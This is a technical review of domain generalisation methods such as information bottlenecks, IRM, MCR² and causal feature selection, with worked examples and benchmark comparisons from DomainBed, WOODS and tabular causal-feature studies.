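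## When does minimising information discard what the model needs?

The methods for evolving domains try to keep useful features that a purely invariant representation would drop. Compression can also discard useful features when nothing drifts, because a feature that is redundant in training may be needed later.

### A backup feature

Suppose two kinds of animal are equally common and, in the training data, head shape, $X_1$, always identifies the animal. Leg shape, $X_2$, identifies it correctly in 95% of cases in every domain, seen and unseen. In the test data, a fence hides the head in 30% of the photographs.

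| Features kept | Entropy (nats) | Training error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.69 | 0% | 85% |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.89 | 0% | 98.5% |

An information penalty makes the model drop $X_2$, the legs, because this lowers the entropy without reducing training accuracy. If the head is hidden in 30% of test cases, the compressed model has to guess in those cases, so its overall accuracy is $0.7+0.3\times0.5=85\%$. A model that uses the legs when the head is hidden reaches $0.7+0.3\times0.95=98.5\%$.

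*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) treats removing redundant factors as a benefit of compression, since it loses no information about the label. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes a drawback of tight bottlenecks, which also discard informative secondary features. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main feature will always be available. The theorems of Ahuja and colleagues require support overlap, so they don't cover this example, where a hidden head is a value of $X_1$ that never occurred in training.

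Such a backup can't be distinguished from a spurious feature using pooled training data. Let $X_3$ be a background cue that is wrong in 2% of cases in one training domain and 8% in another. If the domains are the same size, $X_3$ is wrong in 5% of the pooled cases, the same as $X_2$. But if $X_3$ were right in only 10% of cases in a new domain, falling back on it would give 73% accuracy, which is lower than if the model guessed instead.

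Comparing the domains can reveal that $X_3$ is less reliable in one than in the other. With 1,000 photographs from each, $X_3$ would be wrong about 20 times in one domain and 80 times in the other, a difference far too large to be chance. With 100 from each, the counts would be about 2 and 8, which is much weaker evidence.

The comparison has to consider $X_3$ without $X_1$. IRM would not reject a representation that contains both, because $X_1$ alone determines the label in every training domain. One solution is to cover the head in some of the training images, so that the network has to use another feature, which an invariance penalty can then test. This requires someone who knows what to cover, and a feature that passes the test could still be pseudo-invariant.

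Covering the head in validation images also shows whether compression has removed the backup. If accuracy on these images falls to 50%, while a separate model trained on covered images reaches 95%, the representation has lost useful information.

### When the spurious feature has lower entropy

In the example above, the penalty still keeps one invariant feature, but Deng and Jia give two examples in which IB-IRM keeps none. Both of their examples use the linear classification model of Ahuja and colleagues, with one invariant feature whose sign gives the label.

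IB-IRM can discard an invariant feature that is noisier than a spurious one. Suppose that in training $Z_{\text{inv}}=Z_{\text{spu}}+W$, where $W$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability, and that $Z_{\text{spu}}$ is always $-2$ in one domain and always $2$ in the other. Then $Z_{\text{inv}}$ is $-3$ or $-1$ in the first domain and $1$ or $3$ in the second, and either feature predicts the label perfectly. IB-IRM keeps $Z_{\text{spu}}$ because it is constant within each domain and so has zero entropy there, while $Z_{\text{inv}}$ has 0.69 nats. In a new domain where $Z_{\text{spu}}$ is always $1$ and $Z_{\text{inv}}$ is $-1$ or $3$, the classifier is wrong half the time.

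Each training domain here contains only one class, which is unusual, but the failure does not depend on this. If $Z_{\text{spu}}$ were $\pm2$ with equal probability in both domains, its entropy would be 0.69 nats, still below the 1.39 nats of $Z_{\text{inv}}$.

Suppose the spurious feature encodes the label as $1$ or $-1$ in one training domain, and as $0.5$ or $-0.5$ in the other. The invariant feature takes the values $-4,-3,-2,2,3,4$ with equal probability. Its entropy is 1.79 nats, against 0.69 for the spurious feature, so IB-IRM again keeps the spurious one. In a new domain where the spurious feature's sign is reversed, every prediction is wrong.

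Support overlap for the invariant feature holds in both examples. They violate a different assumption of Theorem 4, that the spurious features are noisy functions of the invariant ones. Deng and Jia prove that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail when two conditions hold:

- A linear rule on the spurious features separates the classes across all the training domains.
- The spurious features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in every training domain.

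Classes are easy to separate when the spurious features have many dimensions. With two classes, if the spurious features take one value per class in each domain, three domains give six points. In seven dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate six points, whatever their labels.

The entropy condition depends partly on the encoder. In the label-copy example, a linear encoder has to keep all six values of the invariant feature, but a non-linear one could keep only the sign, which carries 0.69 nats. The two features would then tie, and the penalty would favour neither.

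#### Asking a person

Deng and Jia's remedy, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), adds a human check to IB-ERM:

1. Train with IB-ERM, and split the input into the directions that the encoder uses and those it ignores.
2. Take one training example and make two artificial copies. Set the used directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the rest unchanged.
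3. Ask a person to label both copies.
4. If the labels are the same, the encoder has used only spurious features. Remove those directions from the data and start again.
5. If the labels differ, keep the model.

In the label-copy example, changing the spurious feature leaves the true label unchanged, so CSIB removes that feature. In the next round, only the invariant feature is left. Changing it changes the label, so the procedure stops.

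Under the paper's assumptions, CSIB recovers the invariant features even from a single training domain. It replaces support overlap with the weaker condition described earlier, that linear rules optimal in training stay optimal in the new domain. The tilted-rule example still violates this condition.

The remedy requires a person who can label the artificial inputs, which may be unrecognisable if they are images. The theory covers only linear models. The check also misses a direction that mixes invariant and spurious features, because changing it changes the label too. CSIB relies on entropy minimisation to prevent such mixtures, but its implementation minimises variance instead.

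Deng and Jia tested larger versions of both examples, with five invariant and five spurious inputs. The table shows test error with three training domains.

| Problem | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy invariant features | 40% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Copy of the label | 18% | 21% | 50% | 50% | 11% |

On the label-copy problem, adding the information penalty to ERM raises its error from 18% to 50%. Ordinary training favours the invariant features there because they separate the classes by a much wider margin, but those features also have higher entropy, which the penalty discourages. CSIB averages 11% error, but its runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

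Tuning explains some of the other failures. In tests with a single training domain, trying ten settings instead of three cut IRM's error from 50% to 0% on the first problem and from 18% to 3% on the second. IB-ERM's error stayed at 50% on both. On Coloured MNIST, CSIB reached 60.0% accuracy, well below the attainable 75% but higher than IB-IRM's 43.8% and IRM's 20.4%.

A practitioner can use the human check without the rest of the algorithm. If editing the background of a few photographs changes the model's predictions but not the labels people give, the model is using a spurious feature.

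### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* offers a more general explanation. It seeks a predictor that is optimal in every possible domain at once, and identifies two necessary conditions:

- **Optimality:** the predictor is optimal in every training domain.
- **Preservation:** the encoder $g$ keeps all the information in the input about the invariant features $g_c(X)$, so that $I(g(X);g_c(X))=I(X;g_c(X))$.

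The encoder needs to preserve information that helps predict the label, because no classifier can recover what the encoder has discarded. The encoder can safely discard other information, such as a cow's breed when the task is only to detect cows.

Optimality becomes sufficient if any one of three further conditions holds: the encoder responds only to the invariant features, the training domains contain every combination of causal and spurious features, or the predictor remains optimal under every transformation that preserves the invariant features. Nobody can verify these conditions with only a few training domains. According to the paper, common methods push models towards meeting them but may break a necessary condition in the process.

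| Method | How it tries to generalise | Necessary condition at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Invariant encoder | Optimality, if label frequencies differ |
| Data augmentation | Transformations | Preservation, if a transformation changes the label, as when recolouring a traffic light |
| IRM | Varied training domains | Neither, but it may add little to ERM |
| V-REx | Varied training domains | Optimality, if the lowest possible loss differs between domains |
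| Information bottleneck | Varied training domains | Preservation |
| Ensembles | Several different representations | Neither; they make preservation more likely |

To analyse the bottleneck, the paper considers the encoder that carries the least information while still allowing optimal predictions in every training domain. It states that this encoder loses invariant information unless one of the sufficient conditions holds, and concludes, contrary to earlier research, that the bottleneck is ineffective.

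That conclusion is too strong, because under the assumptions of Ahuja and colleagues' Theorem 4, the encoder with the least information uses only invariant features and so meets a sufficient condition. Needed information is lost when those assumptions fail, as in Deng and Jia's examples. Their paper also suggests that the minimal encoder tends to keep simple features such as textures and backgrounds. But mutual information does not measure simplicity, and the penalty is the same for one bit about shape as for one bit about background. Any preference for simple features must come from the network or its training.

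The experiments show that a strong penalty does harm. The table gives accuracy on each of four kinds of picture after training on the other three.

| Test pictures | Penalty strength 1 | Penalty strength 10 | Penalty strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 89.8% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Cartoons | 82.4% | 82.2% | 75.9% |
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Sketches | 82.6% | 78.5% | 44.1% |
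| Average | 88.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on photographs barely changes, so the strong penalty does not damage the model in general. Accuracy on sketches collapses, plausibly because the compressed model has lost much of the information about shape and relies on colour and texture, which sketches mostly lack.

The paper's method, subspace representation alignment (SRA), is meant to align domains without breaking either necessary condition. It groups examples by the label probabilities that the model predicts and aligns the domains only within each group. Suppose again that 10% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 50% at another. If the predictions are accurate at both hospitals, then among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% have pneumonia at each hospital. Label frequencies within the group are therefore equal, so alignment no longer forces errors. However, this argument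 assumes that the model is already optimal in every training domain.

SRA averaged 64.6% across five image collections, against 63.3% for ERM and 62.6% for IB-IRM. SWAD, which averages a network's weights from different points in training, scored 66.9% alone, 67.9% with SRA and 65.1% with IB-IRM. These results support the view that combining models preserves useful features, although they do not measure preservation directly.

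Validation on familiar domains could easily miss this kind of loss. A practitioner can detect it by leaving out each training domain in turn and testing the model on that domain as the penalty increases. If performance falls sharply on one left-out domain but holds steady on the others, as with the sketches, this suggests that the penalty has removed a feature the model needs for that domain.

### Causal invariance with few labels

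The analysis above assumes unlimited data from each training domain. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study a developer who has plenty of source data but only $n$ labelled examples from the target domain. The developer uses causal knowledge to identify $K$ candidate predictors, each fitted to the source data with a different subset of features, but does not know which is best in the target domain.

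The number of labels needed depends on the margin $\Delta$, the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others. The theorem covers linear regression with bounded data, enough source data and a limited shift in the inputs. If the best candidate is close enough to optimal, about $\log K/\Delta$ target labels are enough to match it, provided $n$ also exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features.

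With $d$ features, regression on target data alone needs roughly $d/\epsilon$ labels to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error. In the favourable case, causal knowledge reduces this to roughly $d$. For $d=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that means 20 labels instead of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The dependence on the margin is unavoidable. With two candidates and fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target labels, no algorithm can reliably keep its excess error below $\Delta/8$, even with unlimited source data.

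Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can require about $1/\Delta^2$ labels. Kostin and colleagues instead discard candidates that differ too much from a model fitted to the target data. They then combine the remaining candidates, discard those far from the combination, and repeat. If no candidate survives the initial comparison, the procedure returns the target model, so bad source data does little harm.

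Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+U_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+U_3+\mu,\qquad X_4=Y+U_4.$$

All noise terms have variance 1. In the target domain, $\mu$ and the means of both causes rise by $t$. The predictor that uses everything except $X_3$ always has a squared error of $\tfrac12$. The predictor that uses all four features has an error of $\tfrac13+\tfrac{t^2}{9}$.

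| Shift $t$ | Error, all features | Error, without $X_3$ | Margin $\Delta$ | $1/\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 1.2 |

Discarding the unstable symptom therefore helps only when the shift is large. Near $t=1.2$, choosing correctly whether to discard it takes many labels, but a wrong choice barely hurts performance.

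The same example shows the danger of keeping too little information. Suppose two source domains differ only in the mean of $X_1$. Every subset that contains $X_1$ then passes the invariance test, and invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, $X_1$ alone. In the target domain, a predictor that uses only $X_1$ has an error of $2+t^2$, because the mean of $X_2$ has shifted as well. A predictor that uses the larger set $\{X_1,X_2,X_4\}$ still has an error of $\tfrac12$.

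If the best candidate changes whenever the developer redraws the small target sample, the sample is probably too small to detect the performance gap between candidates. The causal knowledge then won't reliably help until the developer has more labels.

Causal knowledge can also determine which features a bottleneck uses. *Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) restricts it to the label's Markov blanket, which consists of the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Given the blanket, the remaining variables add no information about the label, so in linear Gaussian models the restriction loses nothing useful. The predictor transfers if the label's relation to the blanket stays the same in the target domain.

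Javidian tested this on a simulated network of 64 variables, shifting three of them and hiding the trait to be predicted. The linear version explained 57% of the trait's variance, compared with 12% for a neural version. A method similar to the invariant information bottleneck did about as well as the neural version, so the blanket itself may have contributed little. The simulated data were also Gaussian, which favoured the linear version. Javidian recommends monitoring prediction errors in the target domain, which requires at least a few target labels, because a rise can show that the blanket's relation to the label has changed.

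### Can few samples guarantee generalisation?

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, answers yes, provided that training includes a strong enough penalty on the model's complexity. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the result has the form

$$\text{target risk}-\text{training loss}\ \le\ \text{estimation term}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between training and target domains, measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

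The estimation term is supposed to shrink as the amount of data or the penalty grows. But the proof divides by the sample size twice, so it does not establish the claimed rate. Even with a correct rate, the distance term would remain, and Zheng acknowledges that no training method can reduce it without access to the target domain.

That term can easily make the bound useless. The loss can never exceed $M$, so the bound stops being informative once $\bar d$ passes 0.35. In Coloured MNIST, $\bar d$ is about 0.57, which makes the distance term alone about $1.6M$. A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that limits how new domains can differ.

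*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* makes one such assumption, that the training domains are a random sample from a fixed family. A quantity called the domain shattering dimension then determines how many domains a learner needs. Any class of predictors learnable in the ordinary setting is also learnable in this one. The assumption is strong, since hospitals that share their data, for example, are rarely a random sample of all hospitals.

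More domains can partly make up for fewer examples in each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that the number of examples needed per domain falls linearly as the number of domains grows, but only down to a fixed minimum. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies the harder case in which an adversary chooses the domains, and proves lower bounds on the number of source examples any learner needs.

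A learning curve can show whether more examples are likely to help. The developer holds out one domain and trains on increasingly large samples from the others. If the error in the held-out domain levels off far above the error in the training domains, the problem is probably the difference between domains, and more examples from the same sources will not solve it.

### Well-separated classes can still fail

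Maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²) is a related objective that compresses each class while spreading the whole representation out. With representations of length 1, it maximises

$$J=\tfrac12\log\det(I+aM)-\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\log\det(I+aM_y).$$

Here $M$ is the average of $ZZ^\top$ over all examples, $M_y$ is the same average within class $y$, $p_y$ is the share of examples in class $y$, and $a$ depends on the coding precision. The objective is highest when the classes occupy perpendicular directions.

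Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, show that a near-perfect score does not secure good predictions in a new domain. In their model, a stable feature always equals the label, and an environmental feature disagrees with it with probability $\delta$. Each encoder maps the two values of its feature to two perpendicular vectors. The stable encoder reaches the highest possible score, and the environmental encoder falls short by

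$$\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\Big).$$

Replacing $\delta$ with $1-\delta$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the score stays the same when the feature's relation to the label reverses. A classifier trained before the reversal, however, becomes almost always wrong. The table uses $a=8$.

| Feature used | Score before and after reversal | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
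| Stable | 0.511 | 0% | 0% |
| Environmental, $\delta=1\%$ | 0.477 | 1% | 99% |
| Environmental, $\delta=0.1\%$ | 0.507 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Zhou and colleagues also add an invariance constraint, which requires the same linear transformation of the representation to maximise the score in every training domain. The environmental encoder satisfies this constraint for any values of $\delta$, because the constraint depends on the directions of the vectors and not on which label each one indicates. The environmental feature would violate IRM's constraint whenever $\delta$ differed between training domains, since the label probabilities would then differ too.

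The theorem shows that nearly optimal solutions can fail, but not that gradient descent would find one. When $\delta$ is above zero, the stable encoder still scores slightly higher, and every exact optimum of this model gives perfect test predictions. An exact optimum can fail only if $\delta$ is zero in training, in which case the test data contain combinations of features that never occurred in training.

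An experiment on bird photographs suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network trained with MCR² was then tested on birds with the opposite background. It correctly classified 57.1% of the landbirds but only 10.9% of the waterbirds, or 46.8% overall. The results include no figure for ERM, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to the objective.

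A guarantee would require the distribution of $Z$ within each class to stay nearly the same in the new domain (approximate conditional invariance). The coding score does not measure this. A practitioner can instead check accuracy separately for each combination of class and background, and refit only the final classifier on a few labelled target examples. If refitting sharply raises accuracy, the representation still separates the classes, but its relation to the labels has changed.

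## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

The bird experiment included no ERM model, so we can't tell whether MCR² did better or worse than ordinary training. Benchmarks supply this comparison by running every method on the same data. A typical test has five steps:

1. Set one domain aside as the test domain.
2. Train each method on the other domains many times, with different hyperparameters. These are settings that training doesn't adjust by itself, such as the penalty weight.
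3. Pick one of the trained models by a fixed rule.
4. Measure its accuracy in the test domain.
5. Repeat with each domain as the test domain, and average the results.

Most of the disagreement about these methods comes from step 3.

### The rule for choosing settings

In ordinary machine learning, developers choose settings on validation data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed test suite, compares three ways around this:

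- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of each training domain, pool these examples, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting, train several models that each omit one training domain, and score each model on the domain it omitted. Retrain on all the training domains with the best setting. This assumes that all domains are random draws from one larger collection.
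- **Test-domain validation.** Pick the model that does best on labelled examples from the test domain. A real user has no such examples, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark. They allowed each method 20 looks at the test domain, one per setting, at the end of training.

On Coloured MNIST, the rule determines whether IRM looks useful.

| Rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
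| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Each figure averages over three test domains, and colour is misleading in only one of them. When that domain is the test domain, training-domain validation favours models that follow colour over those in which the penalty has worked, as it did in the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues. In the other two cases, the misleading domain is part of the training data, so colour predicts the labels poorly there and using shape improves ERM's training accuracy. An accuracy of 10% in the misleading domain and 73% in the other two would give ERM's average of 52%.

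Leave-one-domain-out validation has a different problem here. With only two training domains, each trial model is trained on just one, so there are no differences between domains to penalise.

Test-domain validation can favour a penalised method because its 20 models differ more from one another. If a few of IRM's models follow shape, checking accuracy on the test labels identifies them, but the same check can't help ERM much if all of its models follow colour.

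Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own model-selection rule is incomplete. As one possible rule, Salaudeen and Koyejo chose models by how well the representation satisfied a conditional-independence requirement, which worked better than choosing by validation accuracy. This rule needs no test labels, but a pseudo-invariant feature can also satisfy the requirement.

### DomainBed

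The first version of DomainBed, from 2020, has seven image data sets. Coloured MNIST and rotated digits are synthetic. The others are Terra Incognita, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (photographs from four older collections), Office-Home (everyday objects) and DomainNet (a larger mix of drawings and photographs). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods with 20 random settings each and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven data sets for ERM and four of the other methods.

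| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six data sets, IRM trails ERM by 1.8 points.

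This ERM baseline also beat the best published results on the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. It reached 85.7% on PACS, against 84.5% for the best earlier method, and 67.5% on Office-Home, against 65.5%. They suspect that ERM did better because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. A new method therefore has to beat a strong version of ERM, but the result doesn't refute the earlier papers, because other methods might gain from the same improvements.

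None of the nine methods has an information-bottleneck penalty. Later experiments on similar collections gave mixed results for such penalties. The invariant information bottleneck averaged 1.7 points above ERM in its own paper, while IB-IRM averaged 0.7 points below ERM in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. Neither difference is strong evidence, because the two methods use different penalties and each paper was written mainly to promote a method of its own.

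### Newer benchmarks and pretrained encoders

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It extends DomainBed's approach to models that combine several kinds of input, testing nine methods on six data sets, and adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs. It also describes two benchmarks that broadened the range of shifts. WILDS collects ten real-world data sets, such as satellite and tissue images, on which large gaps remain even for methods that excel on synthetic problems. NICO++ measures covariate and concept shift separately, and its creators found that older data sets covered only a narrow range of both.

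Pretraining complicates the comparison. In DomainBed, every image network starts from weights trained on other images, except those for the digit datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that supervised pretraining can leak information about the test domain, and recommends self-supervised pretraining or none. It also recommends using several test domains instead of one.

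The PACS results suggest how large the effect could be. ERM scored 97.8% with photographs as the unseen test domain but 79.1% with sketches. ImageNet, the usual pretraining dataset, consists mostly of photographs, so photographs were hardly new to the network.

Larger encoders such as CLIP, trained on captioned images from the web, have considerably improved out-of-distribution accuracy on images. They also make the test harder to interpret, because training data drawn from enough of the web probably includes sketches, cartoons and cows on beaches.

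### WOODS: ten tests on time series

For time series, the main evidence comes from *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with three synthetic and seven real data sets. Three of the researchers had also helped develop IB-ERM.

Domains can be defined in two ways here. For a smartwatch that monitors health, each wearer can be a domain, and the aim is then to ignore irrelevant traits such as wrist size. Each time of day can instead be a domain, so one recording can contain several. The aim is then to avoid a false alarm when someone working at night has a higher heart rate than is usual at that hour.

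To apply existing methods, the researchers compute the risk at every labelled moment and average:

$$R^d(f)=\frac1{n^d}\sum_{(X,Y)}\frac1{|S^d|}\sum_{t\in S^d}\ell\big(f(X_{1:t}),Y_t\big).$$

Here $n^d$ is the number of series in domain $d$, $S^d$ contains that domain's labelled moments, and each prediction uses only the series up to time $t$. IRM and V-REx then apply their usual penalties to these risks.

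The next table shows ERM's performance when the relevant domain is available for training ("seen") and when it isn't ("unseen"). The figures are accuracies, except for electricity demand, where they are errors.

| Data set | Task | What separates the domains | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Fourier | Classify signals by frequency | Reliability of a false cue | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| TCMNIST-Source | Is the sum of two digits odd or even? | Reliability of colour, by video | 68.4% | 10.2% |
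| TCMNIST-Time | Same | Reliability of colour, by frame | 89.4% | 10.0% |
| CAP | Sleep stage from brain recordings | Recording machine | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| SEDFx | Sleep stage from brain recordings | Age group | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| PCL | Imagined movement from brain recordings | Research group | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| LSA64 | Signed words from video | Signer | 86.6% | 53.4% |
| HHAR | Activity from motion sensors | Phone or watch | 93.4% | 84.4% |
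| AusElec | Electricity demand | Months and holidays | 232 | 397 |
| IEMOCAP | Emotion in conversation | Type of change in emotion | 69.1% | 57.7% |

In the last two data sets, all domains occur in training and the aim is to do well in each, so none is literally "unseen".

The 79-point gap on TCMNIST-Time is larger than what a better method could recover. A rule that ignores colour can score at most 75% from the digits, so a score of 89.4% must rely on colour. An invariant model could therefore recover at most about 65 of those points.

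#### Results on the real data

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues followed DomainBed's protocol, with 20 random settings and three repetitions. The table uses training-domain validation.

| Data set | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 62.8% | 63.2% | 58.7% | 48.6% |
| SEDFx | 67.3% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 56.1% |
| PCL | 64.3% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| LSA64 | 53.4% | 57.3% | 45.0% | 46.8% |
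| HHAR | 84.4% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Average | 66.4% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

IB-ERM has the highest average of the nine methods compared, but it closes only 1.1 points of the 13.8-point average gap between seen and unseen domains on these five data sets. SEDFx is the only data set where its lead is more than twice the combined error of the two scores. When the researchers chose settings using test-domain labels, IB-ERM's average lead was 0.9 points, so the way settings are chosen hardly matters here.

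IRM and V-REx do clearly worse than ERM on most of these data sets. A plausible reason is that brain recordings vary from person to person and from machine to machine in ways that also affect the useful signal, so requiring equal behaviour in every domain removes some of that signal.

On IEMOCAP, IB-ERM scored 59.9%, compared with 57.7% for ERM, when the researchers selected models by average performance across domains. On electricity demand, IB-ERM had an error of 394, compared with 397 for ERM. Both differences are within the reported margins of error.

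#### Results on the synthetic data

The synthetic data sets, like Coloured MNIST, contain a false cue that agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of training cases but in 10% of test cases. With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored between 9.2% and 10.4% on all three. The researchers then tuned on the test domain.

| Data set | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Fourier | 12.1% | 18.6% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
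| TCMNIST-Source | 30.3% | 28.1% | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| TCMNIST-Time | 28.6% | 33.7% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

IB-ERM's failure fits the theory, which gives the method no guarantee when the invariant features are only partially informative, as they are here. The theory favours IB-IRM in that case, but WOODS doesn't include IB-IRM.

IRM and V-REx score much higher, but guessing would score 50%. On the two video data sets, they have at most learned to ignore colour, with little sign that they use the digits instead. They clearly use the stable feature only on Spurious-Fourier, where they still score more than 11 points below the attainable 75%.

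#### Other tests on sensor data and drift

*COGS* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, found a gain of about the same size when comparing methods on four wearable-sensor datasets, leaving out one group of data at a time.

| Data set | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | V-REx | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD | 65.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 71.2% |
| PAMAP | 48.6% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 60.7% |
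| WESAD | 47.4% | 47.7% | 45.4% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| DSADS | 78.1% | 79.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 83.9% |

IB-ERM beats ERM by 1.0 point on average. It scored higher in 10 of the 16 test groups, and a result at least that good would occur about 23% of the time if each method were equally likely to score higher in each group. Two independent teams found a one-point gain, which is mildly encouraging but still weak evidence.

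COGS, the researchers' own method, gained far more. It learns latent states from the series, as in the work of Yao, Chen and Zhang, and estimates the probability that each state causes the label. The classifier uses only the states that this estimate selects. COGS then clusters the remaining states to infer the domains, and penalises differences in loss between domains.

Adding the steps one at a time on PAMAP raised accuracy from 48.6% to 53.8% with latent states, to 55.9% with causal selection and to 60.1% with inferred domains. Causal selection added the least accuracy of the three steps, both on PAMAP and on the two other data sets in this experiment. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a better division into domains and a better model of the series, rather than from dropping non-causal states.

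*Wild-Time*, which Yao, Choi and colleagues published in 2022, tests how well models handle gradual change over years. Its five data sets include yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records and news headlines. Accuracy fell by about 20% on average from the training period to later years, and none of the 13 methods tested closed the gap. These methods included IRM and CORAL, but no information bottleneck method.

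### Do causal features transfer better?

Tables of named variables allow a more direct test, because people can choose the causal features by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

They sorted the features using published research. To predict diabetes, for example, they classed education, sex and former smoking as causal. Obesity and diet were "arguably causal", because a diagnosis can also change a person's weight and habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both. The domains in this task were racial groups.

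In all 16 tasks, models using all available features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both familiar and new domains. Models using arguably causal features came next, and those using only strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label.

The causal sets were often tiny. For predicting the length of a stay in intensive care, only 5 of the 7,491 features were causal, so lower accuracy is unsurprising. The drop in accuracy between familiar and new domains is a better test of stability. This drop was smaller for causal features in only one task, where the causal model simply predicted the most common label. In seven tasks it was significantly larger.

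Anti-causal features also helped more than the theory would suggest. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them, even though they did extremely badly there on their own in two of those tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, V-REx, IB-IRM and two other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of the five did better than standard models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt chose all settings on data from the training domains, which could hide the benefit of a penalty if those domains contained a strong shortcut.

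They suggest an explanation for why ordinary training succeeds. If domains differ only in how often each input occurs, and every input that occurs in one domain can occur in the others, then the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. It therefore makes sense to use every feature and fit the data well. This is much like joint support overlap, where Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM succeeds.

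#### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains in three of these tasks. The relation changed most for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, including place of birth and race in the income task. It hardly changed for many non-causal features. If so, Nastl and Hardt's experiment compared unstable "causal" features with stable non-causal ones, and its result is what one would expect.

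They attribute the instability to errors in the causal labels or to hidden confounders. In the theory, the label has a stable relation to its full set of causes, but a data set rarely records all of them.

Their own simulation shows when dropping features pays off:

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the others, and $s$ is 1 in training but can change in testing. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and let $B=\lVert b\rVert^2$. In the new domain, a regression on all features has a squared error of $1+(1-s)^2B$, and a regression on $x$ alone has $1+s^2B$. If $s$ stays at 1, using all features is better. If $s$ becomes $-1$, the errors are $1+4B$ and $1+B$, so using $x$ alone is better. The errors are equal at $s=\tfrac12$, so dropping $r$ reduces the error only if its influence falls by more than half.

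In this equation, $r$ is a cause of $y$, but its effect changes. The simulation therefore compares stable with unstable features and provides little evidence about causal versus non-causal ones.

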